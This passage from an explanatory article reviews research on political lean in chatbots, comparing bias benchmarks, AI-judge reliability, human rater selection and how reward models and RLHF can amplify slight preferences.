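| Rerun without any of the instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
| Same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The rerun shows that 80% is a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.5 gives one-sided answers in ordinary use. A 30-word limit leaves little room for a second argument, and the word "essay" may encourage a model to argue for one position. The Post's figure is still relevant to people who want a one-sentence answer, since it indicates which argument the model gives when it has room for only one.

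GPT-5.5 still leaned left in the rerun. The post's author had two newer models score the answers from the last stage again, this time looking for any preference between the sides. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's, although 81.1% of GPT-5.5's answers included arguments from both sides. The Post's rule therefore errs in both directions, because its instructions made answers more one-sided than usual and its categories missed slant in answers that mentioned both sides. As a commenter on the post notes, a model that always presented both sides and then chose the left-wing policy would count as perfectly balanced.

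### Comparing words, recommendations and sentiment

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, combines four measures because any one might be badly calibrated. Rozado asked models for thousands of policy recommendations and for commentary on public figures, then examined the text.

One measure compares the models' vocabulary with that of politicians. From speeches in the US Congress, Rozado took 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats use much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans use much more, such as "balanced budget". He then calculated how closely a model's use of these phrases matched each party's, using a quantity called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two sets of frequencies $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$, it is

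$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

The $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ terms are the same Kullback-Leibler divergence that RLHF uses as a penalty. It is zero when the frequencies are identical and grows as they differ. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means its language is closer to the Democrats'. All the chatbots had negative scores.

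To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The scores correlated strongly (0.80) with ratings of the outlets' bias by AllSides, a company that classifies news media. The method therefore orders texts well from left to right, but its zero point is less reliable. Rozado's RightwingGPT, a model he had trained on right-wing material, used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. He suggests that Democratic phrases, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English. If so, a neutral writer would also get a negative score.

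For the second measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. It labelled every chatbot's recommendations mainly left-leaning. For the third, it rated the sentiment of text about 290 politicians, judges and journalists as negative, neutral or positive. The chatbots wrote more positively about people on the left. This could be favouritism, but the people on the left and right have done different things, and average ratings don't show which of these explains the gap. The fourth measure was a set of three political quizzes, on which the chatbots again scored left of centre.

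Rozado then standardised the results, subtracting the average for each measure and dividing by its spread, and took the mean of the four. This puts different measures on one scale but discards their zero points, so the combined score can show that one model leans further left than another, but not how far either is from neutral. Of the 20 chatbots, a small Gemma model from Google had the least lean and xAI's Grok Beta the second least. GPT-4o came 17th, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash came last.

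The four measures share some weaknesses, since two rely on GPT-4o mini as a judge and three use text from the same requests. But counting phrases doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, and its result is in the same direction as the others.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic count as bias

OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of their own models, and each used one of its own models as the judge. For its October 2025 evaluation, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. GPT-5 Thinking scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias that OpenAI defined, where 0 means no bias.

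Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. These scores are hard to interpret on their own, because even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score 0. Comparing older and newer models is more useful, though it shows only that the newer ones are closer to OpenAI's own standard.

The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced their objectivity more than charged conservative ones. A model that echoes a liberal user's anger more readily than a conservative user's would have a real political lean, but the questions may also differ in strength, since OpenAI did not write them by swapping the sides in an otherwise identical sentence. One liberal question complains about "racist border militarization" and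 children dying, while its conservative counterpart asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias. That percentage is of all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. If 1% of answers concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean bias in 1% of political answers. The evaluation also left out web search, which seems to explain much of Grok's lean in election tests.

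Anthropic mostly tests whether a model gives both sides the same help. Its November 2025 evaluation used 1,350 mirrored pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

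Anthropic scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. It considers the top four about equal. Anthropic also counted answers that acknowledged opposing views. Among the four models that did so most, the share ranged from 46% for Opus 4.1 to 31% for Llama 4. Refusals were rare, and Llama 4 had the highest rate at 9%.

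Most of these requests already take a side, so the test reveals little about how a model answers users who don't. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against gun control and still favour gun control when asked a neutral question about it. All pairs also count equally, so unequal treatment on immigration, which matters to many voters, affects the score no more than unequal treatment on an obscure topic.

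### Prompts taken from real requests

Companies and academics usually write their own test questions, which may not resemble what users type. To build *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) started with 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They used GPT-4 to find English prompts about political issues and grouped these into 212 topics. They also made 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help, removing the topic but keeping spelling mistakes. For example, "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]" came from a user who wanted a poem mocking Trump's indictment.

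Each topic has a neutral version, such as "capitalism", a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one. Combining every version with every template gives $212 \times 3 \times 3{,}916 = 2{,}490{,}576$ prompts. The researchers ran a subset with 1,000 of the templates on eight models in November 2024 and collected five answers to each prompt. A Llama model then labelled each answer as a refusal or as entirely for, mostly for, neutral, mostly against or entirely against.

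They counted a model as having a default stance on a topic if at least half of its answers to the neutral version had the same label. GPT-4o mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 topics. It was neutral on 69 of these and for or against on the other 111. Some consistent stances are welcome, since 25 of the topics concern crimes or hateful ideologies such as white supremacy. GPT-4o mini was usually neutral about the ethics of abortion, but it consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, two issues on which Americans disagree.

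Default stances also affected the answers when users asked for a particular view. GPT-4o mini usually complied on 167 topics when told to write positively and on 197 when told to write negatively, though it often added a point for the other side. The more it favoured something by default, the harder it was to get a wholly negative text about it (a correlation of -0.65). A conservative who asks for an essay against gender-inclusive language may therefore get a more hedged text than a progressive who asks for one in favour.

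To compare the models with voters, Röttger and colleagues used answers from Democrats and Republicans on iSideWith, a website where visitors vote on political questions. Twenty of its questions matched topics in the benchmark. For each group of voters and each model, they calculated

$$\text{position} = \text{share in favour} - \text{share against}$$

which runs from -1 to 1. On 17 of the 20 topics, the models were closer to Democrats. The average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

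This comparison can make a neutral model look partisan. Voters on the website had to answer yes or no, but a model could write a balanced text, which counts as 0. Democrats were split on the death penalty, with a position of -0.04, so a model that wrote only balanced texts would have matched them almost exactly. The models' positions were around -0.5, well to the left of Democrats, so neutrality doesn't explain the result on that topic. The website's visitors are also volunteers rather than a representative sample, and the 20 topics may not represent American politics.

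The eight models took very similar stances. Röttger and colleagues compared them using the same divergence measure as Rozado, and the largest average difference between any two models was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clearest exceptions concerned China, and the largest Qwen model, from Alibaba, was more favourable to China's political system than the others were. The models came from four developers, so their similarity suggests a shared influence, such as web text or training goals.

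### Training a model to treat both sides alike

A chatbot can avoid giving an opinion and still treat the two sides differently in tone. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, call this covert political bias. When they asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When they asked it to attack Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms, while stressing that Muslims are diverse.

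Their test uses 50 such pairs, including socialism and capitalism, and Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The researchers asked models to argue for and against each subject. One judge compared the two answers in a pair, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective quotation and one-sided caveats, and scored them for "sentiment consistency". Another scored each answer separately for helpfulness, and the average of those scores is the "helpfulness consistency". Higher scores are better on both measures.

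| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Neither score shows which side a model favors. A model that was gentler to conservative subjects would have the same sentiment consistency as one that was gentler to progressive subjects by the same amount. The second score is also misnamed, because it does not compare the two sides. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, as would a model that half-helped both. The choice of pairs can also affect sentiment consistency. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so accurate criticisms of them might differ in tone.

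The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reduce the bias in Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with about 1,000 training prompts. For the prompts about tone, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on every topic. As judge, it then placed each of Qwen's answers on a five-point scale between these two examples. The reward was

$$r = r_{\text{bias}} \times r_{\text{help}}$$

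where $r_{\text{bias}}$ is highest at the midpoint and $r_{\text{help}}$ is higher for more useful answers. Multiplying the two means that a model cannot earn much by being balanced but useless. A separate set of prompts rewarded helpfulness alone. The researchers found that training only on tone made the model evasive, and that training only on helpfulness made it go along with whatever slant the user wanted.

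After training, Qwen scored higher on both measures than every leading model they tested. GPT-5.5 scored the final answers, so Qwen had not merely learned to write answers that Gemini scores highly. Its score on Anthropic's mirrored prompts also rose from 82% to 98%, compared with 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% for GPT-5.5 and 53% for Grok 4.3. Grok 4.3 may treat the two sides less equally than Grok 4, which scored 96% in Anthropic's own test, but the two scores are not directly comparable because Anthropic used a different judge and ran Grok 4 with its system prompt.

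The researchers also had Qwen choose between outcomes that affected different groups, and inferred from its choices how much weight it gave to the lives of people in each group. Before training, it gave every non-white group less weight than white people, the opposite of what Sacks said about almost every model. After training, the weights were closer to equal. Its choices between policies also became somewhat more centrist, although the training had not targeted them.

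This is direct evidence that post-training can make a model's treatment of the two sides much more equal, though the experiment doesn't show what made Qwen's treatment unequal. By contrast, when Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness to Claude's system prompt, Claude's tone became more consistent, but its answers became less helpful by about the same amount.

### When a model is the judge

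Asking 10,000 people is expensive, so most of these tests used a language model to judge the answers. If the judge has the same slant as the model it is scoring, it may rate a slanted answer as neutral. Hall compares companies that grade their own models to students who grade their own exams.

Suppose a model's true lean is $s$, with negative numbers on the left, and that the judge's idea of the centre is at $b$ instead of 0. The judge then reports $s - b$. If $b$ is -0.2, a model that is really at -0.3 appears to be at -0.1, close to neutral. But the judge makes the same error with every model, so the difference between two models' scores stays the same:

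$$(s_1 - b) - (s_2 - b) = s_1 - s_2$$

A politically biased judge can therefore still rank models correctly while misjudging how far they are from neutral. The ranking becomes unreliable only if the size of the error varies between models, for example because the judge scores answers in its own style more favorably. Mirrored prompts help because the judge compares two answers instead of placing one on a scale. But a judge biased toward progressive arguments might still rate a thin progressive essay as equal to a thorough conservative one.

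A judge's errors can exaggerate a left lean as well as hide one. In the news-rating test by Sakhawat and colleagues, models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. A judge that did the same with chatbot answers would make a balanced chatbot look left-leaning. The models were also poor at recognising extremes, correctly identifying 19.2% of far-left articles and 2.0% of far-right ones. Rozado's measure of policy recommendations depends on this kind of classification, so some of the measured lean may come from errors in GPT-4o mini's labels.

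Anthropic checked its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models score some of the same answers. GPT-5 agreed with it on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. The higher agreement doesn't show that the models' scores are accurate, because the models may share a political slant. IssueBench found nearly identical stances in models from different developers.

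The judges also applied the instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite but did not do the task, or in which one side got a better-supported argument, whereas Claude failed such pairs. The disagreement mattered most for Llama 4, the model with the lowest score, so its 66% partly reflects Claude's stricter standard. However, Claude scored Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models, which is some evidence that it did not favour its own family.

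Röttger and colleagues asked their judge only whether a text was for or against something. When they compared its labels with those people had given 500 answers, they found that it almost never confused the two. Judging whether an answer is fair is harder. Hall says models' ratings of political bias often differ from the American public's, and he told Harrison that AI cannot yet predict users' perceptions accurately.

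Phan and colleagues' method has a further risk because the judge's standard becomes part of the training. If Gemini's right-leaning examples were more extreme than its left-leaning ones, the midpoint between them would be right of centre, and Qwen would learn to treat it as balanced. The researchers checked the examples for this problem but did not test any written by people.

### Why the rankings disagree

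The same company can do well on one test and badly on another:

| Test | What earns a good result | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | little left lean on four combined measures | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 19th of 20 | GPT-4o, 17th | Grok Beta, 2nd |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | readers perceive no slant | least slanted | most slanted | second most slanted |
| Anthropic | equally good help for both sides | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97% | GPT-5, 89% | Grok 4, 96% |
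| Washington Post | few left-only answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7% | GPT-5.5, 80% | Grok 4.3, 40% |
| Phan and colleagues | the same tone towards both sides | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40.5% | GPT-5.5, 38.0% | Grok 4.3, 25.2% |

Some of the disagreement comes from changes to the models, since Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 3.1 are very different products. But the Post and Phan et al. tested the same versions within a few months of each other, and their results still differed. Gemini looked far more balanced than GPT-5.5 in the Post's test but only slightly more consistent in Phan et al.'s. Grok 4.3 ranked second in the Post's test and last in Phan et al.'s. The Post asked direct questions and checked whether the answers included both sides, while Phan et al. asked for praise and criticism and compared the tone. A model can present both sides of an argument about religion and still criticise one religion more gently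 than another.

A chatbot can also help both sides equally without seeming neutral. Grok did very well on Anthropic's test in the same year that Americans rated it among the most left-slanted models. A chatbot would get both results if it readily stated positions and just as readily wrote whatever either side requested. A more reserved chatbot might look neutral to readers but write a weaker essay for one side.

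These tests do not measure accuracy, and ranking the models by accuracy could produce a different order again. When the Post asked about conquering territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that it could strengthen the economy. Under the Post's rule, this made Gemini more balanced than the others, although few Americans of either party would want the argument included. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left the user to decide. Hall uses this case to show that a neutral tone can make an answer worse when the evidence is overwhelming.

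It may be just as common for people to see slant in a factual answer. A chatbot that reports economists' evidence against tariffs could count as left-leaning, although many Republicans made the same case before Trump. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall plan to test answers on subjects where the facts are clear. Hall thinks people may perceive bias in a chatbot simply because it says it is giving them the facts.

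## What raters and reward models favour

Tests of a chatbot's answers can reveal a political lean without showing its source. Critics who blame RLHF usually suspect the raters. If the people who compare answers prefer progressive ones, the reward model will learn to score those answers higher, and the assistant will learn to write them. Researchers can check each step separately, although companies publish little about what raters prefer.

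### Who does the rating

OpenAI's 2022 account of InstructGPT is still unusually detailed about its raters. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen answered an anonymous survey, and of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. The survey had no question about politics. The raters for an earlier OpenAI project were more likely to be White and American, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

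The InstructGPT survey makes it unlikely that American progressives did most of the rating. Young graduates in the United States tend to lean left, but a young graduate in Dhaka may have no settled view on American gun laws. The earlier worry that raters guess what their employers want still applies.

The selection process gave OpenAI's staff more influence than the survey suggests. Candidates had to agree with the researchers about sensitive text and rankings, and write replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven. Three of the four selection criteria therefore relied on the researchers' judgement. The fourth was which topics and cultural groups candidates said they felt able to judge. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar practice elsewhere, in which researchers label some data themselves and keep the raters who agree with them most.

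A company could pass on its staff's politics this way without writing any political instructions. Ouyang and colleagues do not compare the politics of the people they accepted and rejected, so whether OpenAI did this is unknown. Only 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinionated content, and 1.1% asked for a moral judgement, so much of any political lean would have had to come from judgements about other things, such as tone or caution.

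Ratings in 2026 come from both people and AI judges, in unknown proportions, so the people in that survey may not represent current raters well. Lambert says a small contract for human comparisons costs around $500,000 and takes six weeks, and that many teams new to the work use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead. Developers now employ people more to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Some also show users two answers and record which one they choose.

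Job cuts are weak evidence of automation. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reports that xAI cut a third of its 1,500-person annotation team. But it was still hiring specialists in fields such as medicine and finance, so it may have wanted different people rather than fewer.

### What the instructions leave open

OpenAI published the instructions it gave raters for InstructGPT's final evaluation. The instructions define a harmless answer partly as one that treats people with kindness and avoids "biased language against a particular group". They define a truthful answer as one that avoids false claims and conspiracy theories. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the user, because she didn't. For borderline cases, OpenAI asked raters to imagine which answer they would want from a customer assistant.

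In these instructions, OpenAI doesn't tell raters to prefer a party, but raters have as much room to interpret "biased language" as an AI judge has to interpret "harmful". OpenAI also had raters put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

xAI gave its raters more openly political guidance. According to CBS News, Business Insider found that the company had told its human "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The same documents said that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should not claim that both sides have merit when they do not. This is better evidence of an attempt to influence politics through raters than anything in OpenAI's published instructions, and the attempt was directed against the left. It does not show that the ratings changed Grok's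 answers.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how much freedom raters have when principles give no clear answer. They took human comparisons of paired answers from two public safety datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. For each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "protect free speech", they had GPT-4o judge which answer in a pair followed the principle better, or whether it favoured neither.

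The principles conflicted on about 15 to 20% of the pairs. On the rest, either no principle favoured one answer over the other, or those that did all favoured the same one. Raters have to use discretion both when principles conflict and when none favours either answer. Even when the principles agreed, raters chose the other answer 29% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14% in Peking University's.

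Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong because the raters had not received this list of 21 principles, and some of the mismatches may be GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, but it was compared with its own judgements.

The conflicts are more informative, because they show which principles usually win. Buyl and colleagues gave each principle $c$ a weight $w_c$, chosen so that when two principles conflict,

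$$P(\text{rater sides with } c \text{ over } c') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_c - w_{c'})}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to principles instead of answers. In Anthropic's data, the principles with the highest weights were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech were near the bottom.

A conservative could reasonably call that order political, since many disputes over speech concern whether preventing offence should come first. But this part of Anthropic's dataset was designed to teach harmlessness, so the low weights for helpfulness and free speech are not surprising. The same raters might have ranked the principles differently when comparing essays on tax policy.

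Replacing people with AI judges would change which principles take priority. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 had fairly similar priorities, with supporting democracy and respecting human rights near the top. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4o and the human raters ranked about 35% of the pairs of principles in opposite orders. A single judging model can also apply the same preference to every comparison, whereas individual raters' quirks partly cancel out across a large workforce.

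### How well reward models copy raters

A reward model learns its raters' choices imperfectly. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small open reward model trained on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs of answers. The model still scored the answer people had rejected higher in 26% of those pairs. This is less worrying given that InstructGPT's raters disagreed with each other about as often. GPT-4 Turbo also tended to agree with the reward model on the disputed pairs, which suggests that some of the human labels were mistakes or close calls.

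Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature added to the score. Harmlessness added 2.09 points, where scores ranged from -8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence added 0.81, though nobody had set out to reward it, and a positive tone also raised scores. When the researchers rewrote answers to sound more positive, the reward model became more likely to disagree with the raters. If one political side's arguments are more often written in positive, eloquent language, that side could score higher even when the raters have no political preference.

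The link between reward models and chatbots may be weaker still. Buyl and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and used them to train two chatbots by RLHF. On Anthropic's data, the reward models ranked the principles much as people had, putting only 14% and 21% of the pairs in the opposite order. The chatbots reversed 71% and 44% of the pairs, slightly more than before RLHF. The researchers inferred the chatbots' rankings from their choices between two answers, so the chatbots' own writing might follow the raters more closely than those choices did.

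### How a narrow majority can become a large one

Where the chain does work, it can exaggerate a preference. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A with a slight left slant and B with a slight right slant, and 55% of raters prefer A. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap between their scores gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

Putting this gap into the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight, gives the new odds of A against B:

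$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the first fraction is 1. With a penalty weight of 1, the new odds are 1.22 to 1, so the assistant gives A 55% of the time, matching the raters. With a weight of 0.1, the odds are 1.22 to the tenth power, or about 7.4 to 1, and the assistant gives A 88% of the time.

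| Raters who prefer A | Assistant gives A, weight 1 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

OpenAI used a weight of 0.02 for InstructGPT. That doesn't mean InstructGPT turned every slim majority into near-unanimity, because the calculation assumes that:

- the assistant has only two answers to choose from
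- the reward model has learned the gap exactly
- training continues until it reaches the ideal solution

In practice, reward models make errors and developers stop training early. The result also depends on how often the starting model gave A. If it did so only 20% of the time, a weight of 0.1 would raise that to 65%. One company's weight can't be compared directly with another's, because their scores may be on different scales, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving the weight.

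The Bradley-Terry model also treats disagreement as noise around a shared preference. On a political question, 55% of raters may firmly want one answer and 45% may just as firmly want the other. The calculated gap is still 0.20, and with a low penalty weight the chatbot rarely gives the minority's answer.

Chance alone could produce a lean. If a population is evenly divided on an issue and a developer collects 100 independent judgements, they will split at least 55 to 45 in one direction or the other more than a third of the time. An AI judge with a slight preference for one answer could create a larger gap by picking that answer every time, since the data would then record a unanimous preference.

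A strong lean in a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that its raters leaned strongly. They may have been almost evenly split.

### Scoring political statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models directly for political lean. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, such as whether to increase or reduce regulation of business. They then compared the average scores reward models gave each side.

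All three open reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The lean was greater in the larger models, but these also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason. The researchers concluded that reward models could be responsible for at least part of the left lean in chatbots.

The evidence about human raters is less direct. UltraRM, the largest of the three, came from a project that collected ratings from AI models. The test also used short political statements, but reward models normally score full answers to users' requests.

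In a second experiment, the researchers took human preferences out of the training data. They trained reward models, based on three sizes of the open base model Pythia, to score true statements (for example, that the British Museum is in London) above false ones. The four datasets covered school science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple facts written by AI models. The researchers removed the political content they found, which was about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others.

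They expected little or no political lean. But in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward models scored left-leaning statements higher on average, and the lean usually grew with model size. This shows that a reward model can lean left without learning from anyone's preferences between answers. Some people also take the result as a sign that the facts tend to support left-wing views, an argument that needs separate treatment.

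The lean varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated an overall gap between the two sides and an adjustment for each topic. Adding the two gives the gap on that topic, with negative numbers meaning that left-leaning statements scored higher:

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Trained only on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | -1.37 | -0.07 |
| Animal rights | -1.36 | -0.01 |
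| Renewable energy | -0.86 | -0.11 |
| Labour unions | -0.67 | -0.23 |
| Death penalty | -0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | -0.35 | -0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The two columns use different score scales, so only the signs and the order of topics are comparable. Both groups of models scored right-leaning statements higher on taxation, although the gap for the ordinary models is small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary models strongly favoured the left on animal rights, while those trained on facts showed almost no preference. On the death penalty, the two groups favoured opposite sides. If the same cause explained both groups' leans, their preferences should be more similar across topics.

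### Could the wording explain the lean?

GPT-3.5 may have written better statements for one side. Fulay and colleagues write that they told it to keep each pair similar in style and length, but the prompt in their appendix contains no such instruction. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is a promise that clean energy will create jobs, while the right-leaning one is a complaint that subsidies waste taxpayers' money. In another, the left-leaning statement supports equal rights for LGBTQ+ people, while the right-leaning one opposes same-sex marriage and says that LGBTQ+ rights "undermine traditional values".

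A reward model that favours a positive tone and penalises hostility could score the left-leaning statement higher in both pairs without any preference about energy or marriage. Given what Revel and colleagues found about tone, this is a serious alternative explanation for the ordinary reward models' preferences.

Two of the researchers read random samples of the statements and found none that were apolitical or labelled with the wrong side. Language models also classified most of the statements correctly, though Gemma's classifications were less certain for the right-leaning ones. Some right-leaning statements, such as one about parents' freedom to choose early education, expressed a conservative position in language more typical of liberals, which might have raised their scores. But these checks don't show that the conservative statements were as appealing as their liberal counterparts.

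They also tested whether style could explain the results of the second experiment. For example, if false statements in the training data contained more words like "not", and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model might give both lower scores. The researchers trained a simple classifier on runs of up to three words to see if it would develop the same lean. It did when trained on the facts written by AI models, so style may well explain that result. On the other three datasets, its lean was not clearly related to the reward models' lean.

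This makes simple word patterns an unlikely explanation for most of the second experiment's results. But a classifier that counts short phrases can miss tone, and the researchers did not run this test on the ordinary reward models' training data. A better test would have people from each party write their own side's statements, then rewrite every statement in both a warm and a harsh tone. If the left-leaning statements still scored higher when the tone matched, wording would be a much weaker explanation.

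A test based on opinion surveys produced a different result. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models, including UltraRM, score the possible answers to 493 Pew Research survey questions. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models' scores were closest to the answers of Southerners with less formal education, and further from those of people at the ideological extremes.

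This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that raters are progressive, but it does not invalidate the earlier result. Many of the questions were not about party politics. One, for example, was about whether robots would take over the respondent's job. The method may also favour groups with mixed opinions. A reward model with only weak preferences would produce nearly equal percentages for every answer, which would resemble the responses of a divided group more than those of committed liberals or conservatives.

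### What a reward model inherits

A reward model starts out as a language model, and it may keep some of that model's biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every token in its vocabulary. In one comparison, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

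They tried 54 versions of the question, half of them negative, such as asking for the worst thing ever. On the positive versions, Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships", lower. On the negative versions, both differences were reversed. The researchers found the same differences in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves assigned to these words, both before and after they were trained as assistants.

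To rule out other causes, they trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training on about 77,000 comparisons, and then stopped narrowing. In other runs with more data, the gap largely closed after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after that many.

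Americans of both parties praise freedom and family, so these values don't divide into left and right. The researchers also looked at words linked to five moral concerns. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Psychologists tend to associate care and fairness more with liberals and the other three more with conservatives, so neither group of models shows a clearly partisan pattern. The experiment started from the assistant versions of Llama and Gemma, so some of what the reward models inherited could have come from Meta's and Google's own post-training.

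Still, the result weakens the claim that a reward model's lean must come from its raters, because two reward models can learn from the same ratings and end up with different values. Inheritance could also help explain Fulay and colleagues' second experiment, since the reward models trained on facts all started from Pythia and may have kept a lean it already had. Such a lean is plausible, because Rozado found that base models' policy recommendations were also mostly left-leaning, though more mildly than chatbots'.

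More preference data made the reward models more alike, so raters do have some influence. But comparing finished reward models cannot separate that influence from the starting model's. In the earlier example, a reward model that inherited a gap of 0.20 in A's favour, and kept it through training, would make the assistant give A 88% of the time even if raters had split evenly. Measuring the raters' influence requires experiments that change the ratings and keep the starting model the same.

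## Comparing models before and after each training stage

If post-training gives chatbots their politics, an assistant should have a stronger political lean than its base model. Researchers can check this when a developer releases both versions, and a few developers also release the versions in between. These comparisons test the model that writes the answers, whereas testing a reward model measures only one influence on it. But developers change many things between versions, so a difference can have several causes.

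### Early comparisons

Two early papers helped spread the idea that human feedback makes models more political. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers to Pew Research surveys with people's answers. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used tests that language models had helped write. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh et al., 2025) cites both for the finding that models tend to have stronger political views after training meant to align them with people.

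A model's political views can become stronger without moving further left. Suppose a base model agrees 60% of the time that the government should protect gun rights, and equally often that it should protect abortion rights. If the assistant agrees with both 95% of the time, its views are stronger but its overall lean has hardly changed.

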